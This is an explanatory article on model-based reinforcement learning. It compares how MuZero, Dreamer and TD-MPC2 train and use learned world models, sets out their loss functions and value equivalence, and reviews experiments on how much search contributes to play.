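The agent's early steps are worthwhile because of nearer rewards that the designers chose, not because of a plan that spans the whole episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each of the 11 items that lead up to the diamond, beginning with a log. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to get a diamond, and at a discount of 0.997, a reward that far away is worth practically nothing at the start.

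### Searching over whole action sequences

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) has nearly the same learned parts as Dreamer and searches every time it acts. It is designed for continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints. Each action of its simulated dog consists of 38 numbers. The method builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again from the new situation.

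Its world model has an encoder, a latent dynamics function and a reward predictor, but no decoder. There is also a policy, and a value function Q(z, a) that scores an action in a latent state. For an imagined sequence of actions, the search calculates

score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

The first three terms are predicted rewards, and the last is a terminal value, which estimates the reward that comes later. Without a terminal value, the search would not account for anything more than three steps away. As Hansen and colleagues point out, optimizing over a short horizon alone is unlikely to solve the full task. If the robot at the fork looked only two steps ahead and had no terminal value, it would miss the loading bay and settle for the parcel.

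To choose an action, the program keeps a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for every number in the sequence, each with a mean and a spread. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a population of 512 action sequences, 24 of them proposed by the policy.
2. The world model runs each sequence forward in latent space, and the program computes the scores.
3. The program takes the 64 best sequences and moves the means and spreads toward them, giving more weight to higher scores.

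The agent scores about 3,000 sequences over six rounds (eight for bodies with 20 or more action dimensions), then samples its action from the distribution for the first step. At the next time step, the search starts from the previous solution, shifted by one step.

MuZero's tree search branches on individual actions and revisits the promising ones. That is hard to do when each action consists of 38 continuous numbers, so TD-MPC2 instead adjusts a probability distribution over actions. Hansen and colleagues describe extending TD-MPC2 to discrete actions as an open problem and suggest that tree search might replace its planner in that setting.

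| Agent | What the search or comparison covers | When it runs | Which code does the comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | A tree of action sequences from the current situation | At every move, in training and afterwards | Hand-written Monte Carlo tree search |
| DreamerV3 | Imagined trajectories from many recorded situations | Only in training | The hand-written training procedure, which scores each trajectory against the critic's prediction |
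| TD-MPC2 | Three-step sequences of continuous actions, plus a learned terminal value | At every step, in training and afterwards | A hand-written optimizer that samples and refines sequences |

Programmers wrote the code that does the comparing in all three cases. In Dreamer, that code is part of the training process, which affects whether the trained agent counts as a mesa-optimizer.

TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3 in all four groups of simulated control tasks that Hansen and colleagues tried, 104 tasks in total. DreamerV3 was sometimes unstable in training on the dog tasks, and it had trouble handling objects precisely. The two performed about equally well on ten tasks with image input. TD-MPC2 also learns a different kind of model, so these results don't isolate the effect of decision-time search either. Hansen and colleagues credit DreamerV3 with strong results in Atari and Minecraft,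 where TD-MPC2 cannot run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s, but lists reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as unsolved.

A smaller experiment by Hansen and colleagues shows the effect of searching when acting more directly. TD-MPC2 trains several copies of its value function, and their estimates are probably unreliable where they disagree. Hansen and colleagues took an agent trained on recorded data from 80 tasks and changed only the scoring rule in its search, subtracting a penalty for disagreement and leaving every network unchanged. A moderate penalty raised the agent's average task score from 56.5 to 62.0 out of 100, while a penalty ten times as large lowered it to 44.1. Whoever controls the scoring rule of an agent that searches at decision time can therefore change its behaviour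 immediately, whereas a trained Dreamer actor has no scoring rule to edit.

### Dreamer 4 and later work

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Its training data consisted of 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its world model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and has 2 billion parameters including the part that compresses the video, compared with 400 million for the largest version of DreamerV3.

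Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict video from past images and actions. The agent then learns to imitate the human players on 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or making a stick, and to predict whether a task has succeeded. In the last phase, the agent practises in imagination. The world model is frozen, and reinforcement learning changes only the policy and the value function.

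Training an agent in a learned world is risky if the world model predicts success too often. Half of the training data consisted of sequences in which players completed one of the tasks, and learning from these might have biased the model in this way. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the video predictions only on the other half, which they sampled evenly from all the recordings. They also designed the transformer so that the current task can influence its predictions about the world only through the actions. Otherwise the model might predict logs because the task was to find logs.

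Dreamer 4's policy update also differs from DreamerV3's. It uses only the sign of the advantage (return minus predicted value). Actions that did better than expected become more probable, and the others become less probable. A penalty limits how far the policy can move from the imitation policy it started with. MuZero's search has a similar penalty for leaving its policy prior, but it measures the divergence in the other direction, which prevents the search from dropping an action that the prior allows. Dreamer 4's penalty discourages actions that the human players would hardly ever have taken and for which the world model has seen little data.

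In the main experiment, the agent played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each, in random worlds and starting with nothing. It saw only the screen and controlled the mouse and keyboard. Hafner and colleagues also tested the same agent before its imagination training, so the difference shows what the practice added:

| Item | Before imagination training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
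| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Imagination training hardly changed success rates on the early items, where imitation already worked well, and helped most with the late ones. It also cut the average time to reach the iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The diamond figure rests on seven successful episodes, all from the agent trained in imagination. If both versions were equally good, all seven would come from that agent only about once in 128 cases, so the improvement is probably real, but the agent still fails to get a diamond in almost every episode.

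This is good evidence that background planning can improve a policy beyond the behaviour it copied. It is weaker evidence of long-range planning, because people supplied the order of the subtasks. During the test, the agent used its skills to work through a fixed list of 25 instructions: mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, and so on until "mine diamond". Hafner and colleagues describe no search at decision time for Dreamer 4 either.

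A person also played inside the world model to test it separately. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason, so an agent that practices inside the model is exposed to these errors.

*DiffDreamer* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the imagined world with known physics to train a quadrotor drone to fly through moving gates. A learned world model predicts how the gates will move, while a physics simulator calculates the drone's motion under the same actions. The simulator's equations are differentiable, so the program can determine how a small change in an action would affect later rewards for smooth flight. The critic handles rewards that come all at once, such as passing a gate. In the experiments,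 the drone performed better with this method than with the learning-based and classical planning baselines. In flight, the actor turns its current state directly into commands for thrust and rotation.

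## Are the modules really trained on one objective?

Saying that all the modules of MuZero or Dreamer train on one objective, reward, is a common simplification. MuZero does have a single loss (the number that training reduces), but that loss measures prediction errors and has no term for earning reward. Dreamer has separate losses for its world model, critic and actor, and by design, the actor's loss does not change the world model.

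### MuZero's loss

Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero on positions from stored games. For a position at time t, the loss is

l(θ) = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c · ‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to K = 5, and θ contains the parameters of h, g and f together. Each term in the square brackets compares a target from the stored game with a prediction. The reward term compares the reward u that the agent received with the predicted reward r. The value term compares a return z, calculated from the rest of the game, with the predicted value v. The policy term compares the search policy π with the policy network's output p. The last term is weight regularization, which penalizes large parameters.

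To calculate the loss, the program runs h on the observations up to the chosen position. It then unrolls the model by running g five times, using the actions the agent took in the stored game. At the starting position and after each step, f outputs a policy and a value for the comparison. Reward predictions start at k = 1 because g needs an action to predict a reward. In Atari, z consists of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate for the position after them. In board games, z is the final result, and the loss has no reward term.

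The gradient of each error runs back through f, through every earlier use of g, and into h. If the value predicted three steps ahead is wrong, the correction can change all three functions. Errors in the predicted policy can also change all three, so the world model learns partly from how well the network imitates the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues contrast this with agents that learn a representation, a model and a plan separately, and so cannot adapt the representation and model to planning.

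The single loss is still a sum of different error terms, and the designers choose the weight of each. In MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that learns from less experience, they reduced the weight of the value term to 0.25 and left the reward and policy terms at 1.

### How better predictions lead to better play

A network could have almost no prediction error and still play badly. If the search returned the policy network's own probabilities, the policy term would already be at its minimum, and the policy would never change, however little reward it earned. MuZero improves because the search that its policy network imitates usually plays better than the network alone.

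The six simulations at the delivery robot's new fork gave left 2 visits and right 4. The policy target is therefore 1/3 for left and 2/3 for right, while the policy network had predicted 0.6 and 0.4. The policy term is the cross-entropy between the two:

lᵖ = −(1/3 · log 0.6 + 2/3 · log 0.4) = 0.78

Its lowest possible value is 0.64, which the network would reach by predicting exactly 1/3 and 2/3. Training moves the prediction in that direction.

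Suppose the robot turns right, turns left at the second fork, and receives the reward of 1 that g predicted. Both reward predictions (0, then 1) were correct. But the value network had assigned 0.25 to the spot after the right turn. If no more rewards follow, the target for that value is 1, so training raises it too.

If the policy network learned its new target perfectly and nothing else changed, all six simulations of another search at this fork would go right, because right would start with the higher prior and the search would find the reward in simulation 2. The policy target for right would then be 1, up from 0.67 after the first search and a prior of 0.4 before it. Real training is slower because each update covers many positions and the program adds exploration noise.

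The loop can also amplify mistakes. If g's predicted reward of 1 had been wrong, the visit counts would have been the same, and the policy would still have learned to turn right. Training corrects g only after the robot goes there, receives no reward, and the stored game supplies a reward target of 0.

The program stores the search policies as fixed numbers, so no gradient passes through the search. Training adjusts g to match the targets more closely, not to make the search find higher returns. The agent still gets higher returns because a search with better predictions generally picks better actions.

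The targets also change as the networks improve. The program that plays new games uses a copy of the networks that is at most 1,000 training steps old, and MuZero Reanalyze repeats old searches with recent parameters to produce new policy targets for 80% of its updates. At any moment, gradient descent reduces a specific loss, but the parameters that minimize it change with the targets. This complicates the account by Hubinger and colleagues, in which the base objective of reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. In MuZero, gradient descent reduces prediction errors, while the expected return rises through the cycle of searching, playing and imitating the search results.

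### A model that need not resemble the world

MuZero's loss never compares a latent state with anything in the environment. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the goal as value equivalence, meaning that planning in the learned model should give the same result as planning in the real environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise definition. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and a function v that scores states, and looks one step ahead:

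(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the first spot in the robot's right corridor is worth 9 when the corridor is clear and 0 on the one day in five when crates block it. On average, the spot is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2. A deterministic model could leave out the crates and predict that a right turn always leads to a spot worth 7.2, though no such spot exists. With a discount of 0.9, the model's score for turning right is 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, which matches the true average discounted value.

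This only works for the value function in the example. If the robot's task changed to finding crates, a clear corridor might be worth 0 and a blocked one 5. The correct average would then be 1, but nothing in the earlier training would make the imaginary spot worth 1. An engineer also could not expect a value function from a different training run to work with this world model, because joint training gives the latent states a meaning that only these modules share.

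Requiring the model to be right for more policies and functions leaves fewer acceptable models. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 free numbers. If the model has to be right for both actions and 5 independent functions, at most 100 remain free, by Grimm and colleagues' bound. With 10 independent functions, only the true probabilities are acceptable.

A model of limited size may do better if it only has to capture what affects the values. The standard alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it also uses capacity on details that don't affect the values. They compared the two methods in three small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. They trained models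 of limited capacity on data from random actions, planned with each model, and tested the resulting policies in the real task. The value-equivalent models generally did better, especially when capacity was tight.

A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), relaxed the requirement. A model is properly value equivalent if every policy in the chosen set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains all policies. Planning perfectly in any of these models gives a policy that is also optimal in the real environment. For example, if the background of an image has no effect on rewards, the model can predict anything about it.

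Including all deterministic policies is enough, but leaving out even one can break the guarantee. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model may underestimate its value, and planning will then choose a worse one. MuZero trains only on actions from its own games, so the guarantee does not cover strategies it has hardly tried.

Grimm and colleagues first suggested the connection to MuZero as a conjecture. In the sequel, they argued that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A change to MuZero based on this connection gave a small but significant improvement in Atari. One of their inequalities shows how the accuracy of the model is related to that of the value function:

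‖v_π − T̃ᵏv_π‖ ≤ (γᵏ + γⁿ) · ‖v_π − v‖ + ‖Tⁿv − T̃ᵏv‖

Here v_π is the true value function of policy π, v is the current estimate, T is a one-step lookahead in the real environment, T̃ is the same lookahead in the model, and ‖ ‖ is the largest error over all states. The left side is the error the model would make over k steps with a perfect value function. The last term is the disagreement between k steps in the model and n steps in reality, which training can reduce. MuZero's Atari settings correspond roughly to k = 5 and n = 15, because five real steps precede the ten-step value target. With γ = 0.997, γᵏ + γⁿ is about 1.94, so if the last term fell to zero, the model's error could still be up to 1.94 times the worst error in the value function. The inequality therefore guarantees an accurate model only if the value function becomes accurate too.

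### When the model itself is random

Value equivalence is about expected values, but training uses samples. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that this causes a systematic error when the world model is stochastic, meaning that it samples the next state at random. They call a loss calibrated if minimizing it also minimizes the error that it stands for. MuZero's loss fails this test for stochastic models. In the simplest case, and leaving out a constant that does not depend on the model, the expected loss is

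(mean value in the model − mean value in reality)² + variance of the values in the model

The first part is the error that matters. The second part penalizes the model for being random, even when the environment is random too.

In the corridor example, a perfect model predicts a clear corridor with probability 0.8. Its mean value, 7.2, is correct, but its loss is 12.96, the variance of the values 9 and 0. A model that always predicts a clear corridor has no variance, so its loss is just its squared error, (9 − 7.2)² = 3.24. This model has the lower loss even though it overestimates the value.

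The value function can learn the wrong values even if the model is perfect. When the real corridor is blocked, the model may still sample a clear one. Training then moves the value of a clear corridor toward the return from a blocked one. Over many samples, both values approach the average of 7.2 instead of 9 and 0, and a search could no longer use them to distinguish a clear corridor from a blocked one.

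Voelcker and colleagues correct the first problem by sampling at least two successors from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss. This correction isn't enough to give the right value for each state, so they recommend training the value function with a standard loss instead.

The bias comes from randomness in the model, not in the environment. *λ-models* (2023) had presented a similar bias as a problem of stochastic environments, but in the later analysis, MuZero's loss is calibrated for deterministic models whether the environment is deterministic or stochastic. The original MuZero uses a deterministic model, so it avoids the problem. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under certain continuity assumptions, there is a deterministic latent model that predicts the correct expected values one step ahead in a stochastic environment, as the imaginary spot worth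 7.2 does. They did not prove that training will find such a model. Stochastic MuZero uses a stochastic model, and its designers did not adapt the loss to it.

In 1,000 small random problems, the uncorrected loss gave poor value estimates even when the environment was deterministic, because the models started out very random. The corrected loss gave the lowest errors except in nearly deterministic problems. In harder simulated tasks, the correction clearly helped a humanoid learn to move but made little difference for a dog.

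Many later agents, including TD-MPC2, supplement a MuZero-style loss with an auxiliary loss that trains the dynamics function to predict the encoder's output for the next observation. The model can then learn useful transitions before the value function is accurate, which helps when rewards are rare. In Voelcker and colleagues' humanoid tasks, agents that trained the model with a value-based loss achieved very little without this auxiliary loss.

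But the two losses can conflict. In a random environment, the auxiliary loss is lowest when a deterministic model predicts the average of the possible next latent states. The value of that average state equals the average of the states' values only if the value function is linear in the latent state (apart from a constant). Otherwise, the average of "clear" and "blocked" might have a value of 3 instead of 7.2.

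### Dreamer's separate losses

DreamerV3 trains its three networks at the same time, but each has its own loss:

| Network | What lowers its loss |
|---|---|
| World model | Reconstructing observations, predicting rewards and the ends of episodes, and bringing the encoder and the dynamics predictor into agreement |
| Critic | Giving a higher probability to the returns calculated from imagined and recorded trajectories |
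| Actor | Making actions with better-than-expected returns more probable, and keeping some randomness |

The world model's loss is itself a weighted sum:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred covers the reconstructions and the predictions of rewards and episode ends. L_dyn moves the dynamics predictor's output toward the encoder's, and L_rep moves the encoder's output toward the dynamics predictor's. Hafner and colleagues gave L_rep a small weight so that the encoder's output does not become easier to predict by losing useful details.

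In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) kept the gradients of the actor and critic from affecting the world model, because they would make its predictions incorrect and too optimistic. They used an earlier version of Dreamer on four physical robots, including a four-legged one that learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour.

The actor is trained to maximize imagined return. If that objective also trained the reward predictor, the easiest way to improve would be to predict more reward. The predictor could raise its estimate for the parcel in the left corridor from 2 points to 20, and the imagined return would rise although nothing in the building had changed. If the critic's loss on imagined trajectories also trained the world model, the model could lower that loss by imagining futures whose returns are easy to predict.

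Gradients can still pass through the world model when these updates are blocked. For continuous actions, Wu and colleagues calculate how a small change in an action would affect the imagined return by backpropagating through the dynamics network, but they use the result to update only the actor's parameters.

MuZero can train its modules together without the same danger because predicting a higher reward does not in itself reduce any of its loss terms. If it predicted 20 points for the parcel, the reward error would increase as soon as a stored game included the true reward of 2.

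In DreamerV3, the separation is less strict. Hafner and colleagues tested two reduced versions on 14 tasks, one that stopped the gradients of reward and value predictions from shaping the world model's latent states, and one that stopped the reconstruction gradients. The first test implies that value gradients reach the world model in the full agent. They probably do so through the critic's loss on recorded sequences, since the encoder computes the latent states for those sequences from real observations. This is probably safer than training the world model on the actor's objective, because the critic's targets on recorded sequences include real rewards.

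DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients rather than on the signals from rewards and values. This is evidence against a simple argument for value equivalence. Reconstruction seems like a clear case of objective mismatch, the gap between a model's training loss and its usefulness for choosing actions, since it makes the model represent wallpaper as carefully as crates. But Grimm and colleagues' experiments used small models that could not represent everything. A large network has more room for irrelevant detail, and reconstruction lets it learn from every image even when rewards are rare. Which loss works better therefore probably depends on model size and how often rewards arrive.

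### Training the model and policy on one bound

Some methods do train the world model and the policy on a single objective tied to the return. Voelcker and colleagues mention two that use a variational formulation: *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2022) and *Simplifying Model-based RL* (Ghugare and colleagues, 2023). A variational method replaces a quantity that is hard to maximize with a more tractable lower bound.

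A basic bound of this kind follows from a standard inequality. Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ in the real environment under the current policy, q(τ) its probability in the learned model under the same policy, and R(τ) its return, which has to be positive. Then

log E_p[R(τ)] ≥ E_q[log R(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)]

The left side is the logarithm of the true expected return. The right side is an average over imagined trajectories, with a penalty for those that are more probable in the model than in reality. Changing the policy or the model to increase the right side raises a lower bound on the true expected return. The agent does not know p, so it has to estimate the penalty from recorded experience.

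Suppose that turning right returns 8.1 on a clear day and 1 on a blocked day, when the robot has to make a detour. The true expected return is 0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.68. The bound, converted back from logarithms, depends on the model:

| Model's probability of a clear corridor | Return expected by the model | Guaranteed minimum from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (the true probability) | 6.68 | 5.33 |
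| 0.97 | 7.89 | 6.68 |
| 1.00 | 8.10 | 6.48 |

The best model for this objective overestimates the chance that the corridor is clear, putting it at 97%, because the bound is tightest when the model gives extra probability to trajectories in proportion to their returns. The penalty keeps this optimism from inflating the bound, which never exceeds 6.68. This objective solves the problem that Wu and colleagues describe by letting through the gradients that make the model optimistic and subtracting a correction, whereas Dreamer blocks those gradients.

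Training on a single objective of this type therefore does not make the model describe the environment accurately. An engineer who read the predictions of the best model in the table would conclude that the janitor blocks the corridor about one day in 33.

### Model and policy as players in a game

When the modules have separate losses, it may be more accurate to describe training as a game. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran et al., 2020) treats the model and the policy as the two players. In a simple version, the model minimizes its prediction errors on the data the policy collects, and the policy maximizes the return the model predicts. Each player's result depends on what the other does, and there need not be a single quantity that both improve.

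Such a game can settle on a poor policy. Suppose the delivery robot has always turned left and collected the parcel worth 2. Its world model predicts this perfectly and, having no data from the right corridor, predicts no reward there. The model cannot reduce its error on the data it has, and the policy cannot raise its predicted return by turning right. Neither changes, although turning right would return 8.1.

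MuZero can get stuck in the same way despite its single loss, because its search also relies on a model that learns only from the agent's own games. The exploration noise in MuZero and the entropy term in Dreamer make getting stuck less likely by occasionally sending the robot down the other corridor. Once the robot has found the loading bay a few times, the model's data changes, and turning left is no longer the policy's best choice.

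## How much do search and the learned model add to MuZero's play?

MuZero's search picks the agent's moves and produces the targets its policy network learns from. Good play could therefore come from comparing possible futures before each move, or from a policy network that has already learned most of what a search would find. Several groups have tested this by giving trained agents more or less search, or by removing one part of the system and measuring how much worse it plays. Searching at every move makes a large difference in Go, but in most of the Atari and control tasks that researchers have tried, search matters mainly during training.

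### Longer searches for a trained agent

The simplest test leaves the trained networks unchanged and varies only the number of simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran this test in Go. MuZero had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and in the test it could search for up to 10 seconds. It played about as well as AlphaZero, which had the same search time and used the true rules. This is surprising because training unrolls the dynamics function for only five steps, and errors could have built up in the much deeper searches. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues report that 400 simulations reach an average depth of about 15 on a small Go board. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the learned model, since AlphaZero also has its own policy and value networks.

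Search added much less in Atari. Across all 57 games, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, with a small decline for much longer searches. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to no search because it visits only the action with the highest prior, and the program then plays that action. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". This is an example of amortization, which means training a network to give directly the answer a search would have computed.

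Throughout training, MuZero played better with search than without it in both Go and Ms. Pacman, so the policy network did not entirely replace the search. The gap was much larger in Go.

Guei and colleagues ran a similar test on much smaller agents they trained themselves. In 9 by 9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to line up five stones, more simulations led to stronger play. In Pong, the number of simulations made no difference because the agent could get the best possible score anyway. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search used thousands of simulations. They found the same contrast between board games and Atari, though their test was not an exact replication.

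Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether errors in the learned model explain why long searches help so little in Atari. On seven tasks, they replaced the learned model with the real simulator but kept the trained policy and value function. With the learned model, using 625 simulations per move instead of the agent's usual number lowered scores by a median of 4.7 percentage points. With the simulator, scores rose with more simulations in six of the seven tasks, but the median gain over the usual agent was only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman, however, more than doubled. That gain probably overstates what a better model could achieve, because the simulator contains information the agent cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

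Model errors therefore seem to harm long searches. But in most of these tasks, even a perfect model would add little when the agent chooses an action.

### What search adds during training

During training, search supplies the targets that the policy network imitates. It also chooses the actions, which determine what experience the agent collects.

Hamrick and colleagues separated these effects by training several versions of MuZero on eight tasks, ten times each. In the table, 0% is an untrained policy's score and 100% is the full system's. "One step" means the search looked only one action ahead.

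| Version | Search for policy targets | Choice of actions in training | Choice of actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full | Full search | Policy network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full | Full search | Full search | 100% |

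Most of the improvement over the One-Step version came from search during training. Better targets and better experience each added about 20 points, and together they added about 44. Search in the test added the last 10. (The One-Step version also trained its model to predict only one step ahead instead of five, so search may not account for the whole difference.)

The medians hide large differences between tasks:

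| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Cheetah (make a simulated animal run) | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Humanoid (make a simulated body stand up) | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman) | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
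| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| 9 by 9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |

The last column shows how well the policy network plays by itself after full search-based training. In six of the eight tasks it reaches at least 87% of the full system's score, but in Acrobot it reaches only a third. In Go, it won 40% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, while the full system won 72%.

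Even a small percentage loss from removing search can matter. The full system solved 97% of Sokoban puzzles and the policy network alone solved 85%, so the agent failed five times as often without search. A single wrong push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, and an agent that doesn't search can't detect the mistake before making it.

Each of the two uses of search in training was also necessary in at least one task. The Data version solved no Sokoban puzzles, although a full search chose its moves during training. The Learn version made no progress in Acrobot, where rewards are rare and an agent that acts from an untrained policy seldom finds them. A poor model was part of the problem, since the Learn version began to earn rewards when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct observations. This extra training hardly changed the results in the other tasks where they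 tried it, so the general pattern probably does not depend on MuZero's unusual type of world model.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier removed search altogether. They kept the network size and amount of training the same but used Q-learning, a standard method that learns a score for each action without planning. In Ms. Pacman, this version matched the final score of R2D2, a leading agent without a world model, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. The experiment both changed the training method and removed search at test time. Since the policy network in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment kept 92.5% of the full score in Ms. Pacman, most of the gap with MuZero probably arose during training.

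Search can help training even when it is very short. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained agents on Ms. Pacman with different numbers of simulations per move and tested them all with 50. Agents trained with only six simulations learned an effective policy, even though six is too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions once. Agents trained with more simulations scored much higher. Danihelka and colleagues found that ordinary MuZero failed to learn 9 by 9 Go with 16 simulations. That game has 82 possible actions, so a short search leaves out far more of them than in Ms. Pacman.

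### How deep does the search have to be?

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search tree during training to one, two, three or five steps, without changing the number of simulations. They measured how well the policy network played by itself. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and two steps were enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go.

Deeper trees still produced stronger policies in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96 in Go but −0.88 in Minipacman, where deeper searches made the policy worse. This fits the earlier result that the Data version, whose targets came from one-step searches, did better in Minipacman than the version with full searches.

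A shallow search is enough when the value function is accurate, as it was at the delivery robot's original fork. In the six-simulation example, the value function rated the wrong side higher, so the search had to go two steps deep.

In another experiment, the PUCT rule chose only the first action of each simulation, and the program sampled later actions from the policy instead of comparing alternatives at every node. Only Go showed any sign of an effect, and the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). This simplified search resembles Dreamer's imagined trajectories. For training a policy on these tasks, comparing different first moves seems to matter, but carefully comparing later moves adds little.

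These results may partly reflect the choice of tasks. Hamrick and colleagues point out that many popular test environments, possibly including Sokoban, may not require sophisticated reasoning. An agent that gains little from deep search in Cheetah might gain a lot in a task where only one exact sequence of moves succeeds.

Running more simulations during training, rather than deeper ones, improved the policy in all eight tasks, at least up to a point. In many tasks, running too many made it worse again.

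### Where the learned model is accurate

The search compares futures that the learned model predicts, so it matters which predictions are right. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents each on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that the same actions earned in the real environment. For a sequence of h actions, the error is

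error = | Σ γᵏ · uₖ − Σ γᵏ · rₖ |

where k runs from 0 to h − 1, u is the real reward and r is the predicted one.

Suppose the delivery robot always drives straight to the loading bay. Its stored games include this trip thousands of times, and the model correctly predicts a return of 8.1. If the robot turned round after one step, it would earn nothing, but the model might still predict 8.1, as if the robot had reached the bay. Training would not correct this error, because no stored game includes that sequence.

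He et al. found this pattern in all three environments. They calculated the error for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Even for the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero only over a few steps and grew as predictions got longer. So although MuZero's loss is meant to produce value equivalence, the trained model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

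The comparison across training times matters most for planning. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating better policies the same agent learned later. A search in such a model may rate a better strategy too low, and more simulations would not help. The effect was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because He and colleagues could compare only five steps there.

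To examine the latent states more directly, Guei and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder like Dreamer's, which turns the states into pictures of the board or screen. The decoder's loss also shapes the latent states, so they may contain more visual detail than in the original MuZero. The decoder did not affect playing strength much.

The decoded boards in Go and Gomoku were accurate after a few imagined moves but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, errors appeared first in small moving objects. The decoder could not show the ball in Breakout even when the latent state came directly from the real screen. Atari predictions also drifted from the real game after more than five steps, the number used in training, while board game predictions stayed close to the real game for much longer.

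Guei and colleagues then decoded the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku. The decoded pictures were clear for positions that could occur in a real game, but became blurry when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued past the end of the game. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, but the model's value still favoured Black. In 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end, which is what MuZero's training is designed to produce. A latent state can therefore decode to a blurry picture of the board and still give the search an accurate value.

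### Why the errors do not ruin the search

The search compares averages over many nodes, so errors in individual values may cancel out. If an action's true value is μ and the predictions have errors δ, the search's average after n simulations is

Q = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

Suppose the true value is 0.6 and four nodes have predicted values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. Single predictions are off by as much as 0.3, but their average of 0.575 is off by only 0.025 because the errors mostly cancel. Guei and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in Go, where averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps were much more accurate than single predictions at the same depth.

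Averaging predictions helps only when some are too high and others too low. In Pong, it had no clear effect because the predictions were consistently too high or consistently too low. An error that is the same for every action does no harm, since it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But results from He and colleagues suggest that errors are larger for unfamiliar actions, and averaging cannot remove a bias that favours one action over another.

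The policy prior reduces this problem because it directs most simulations to familiar actions. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole by comparing search with the trained prior to search with a uniform prior. With the trained prior, the search stayed closer to the policy's preferences, and the model's predictions along the simulated paths were more accurate. The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search where the model is reliable.

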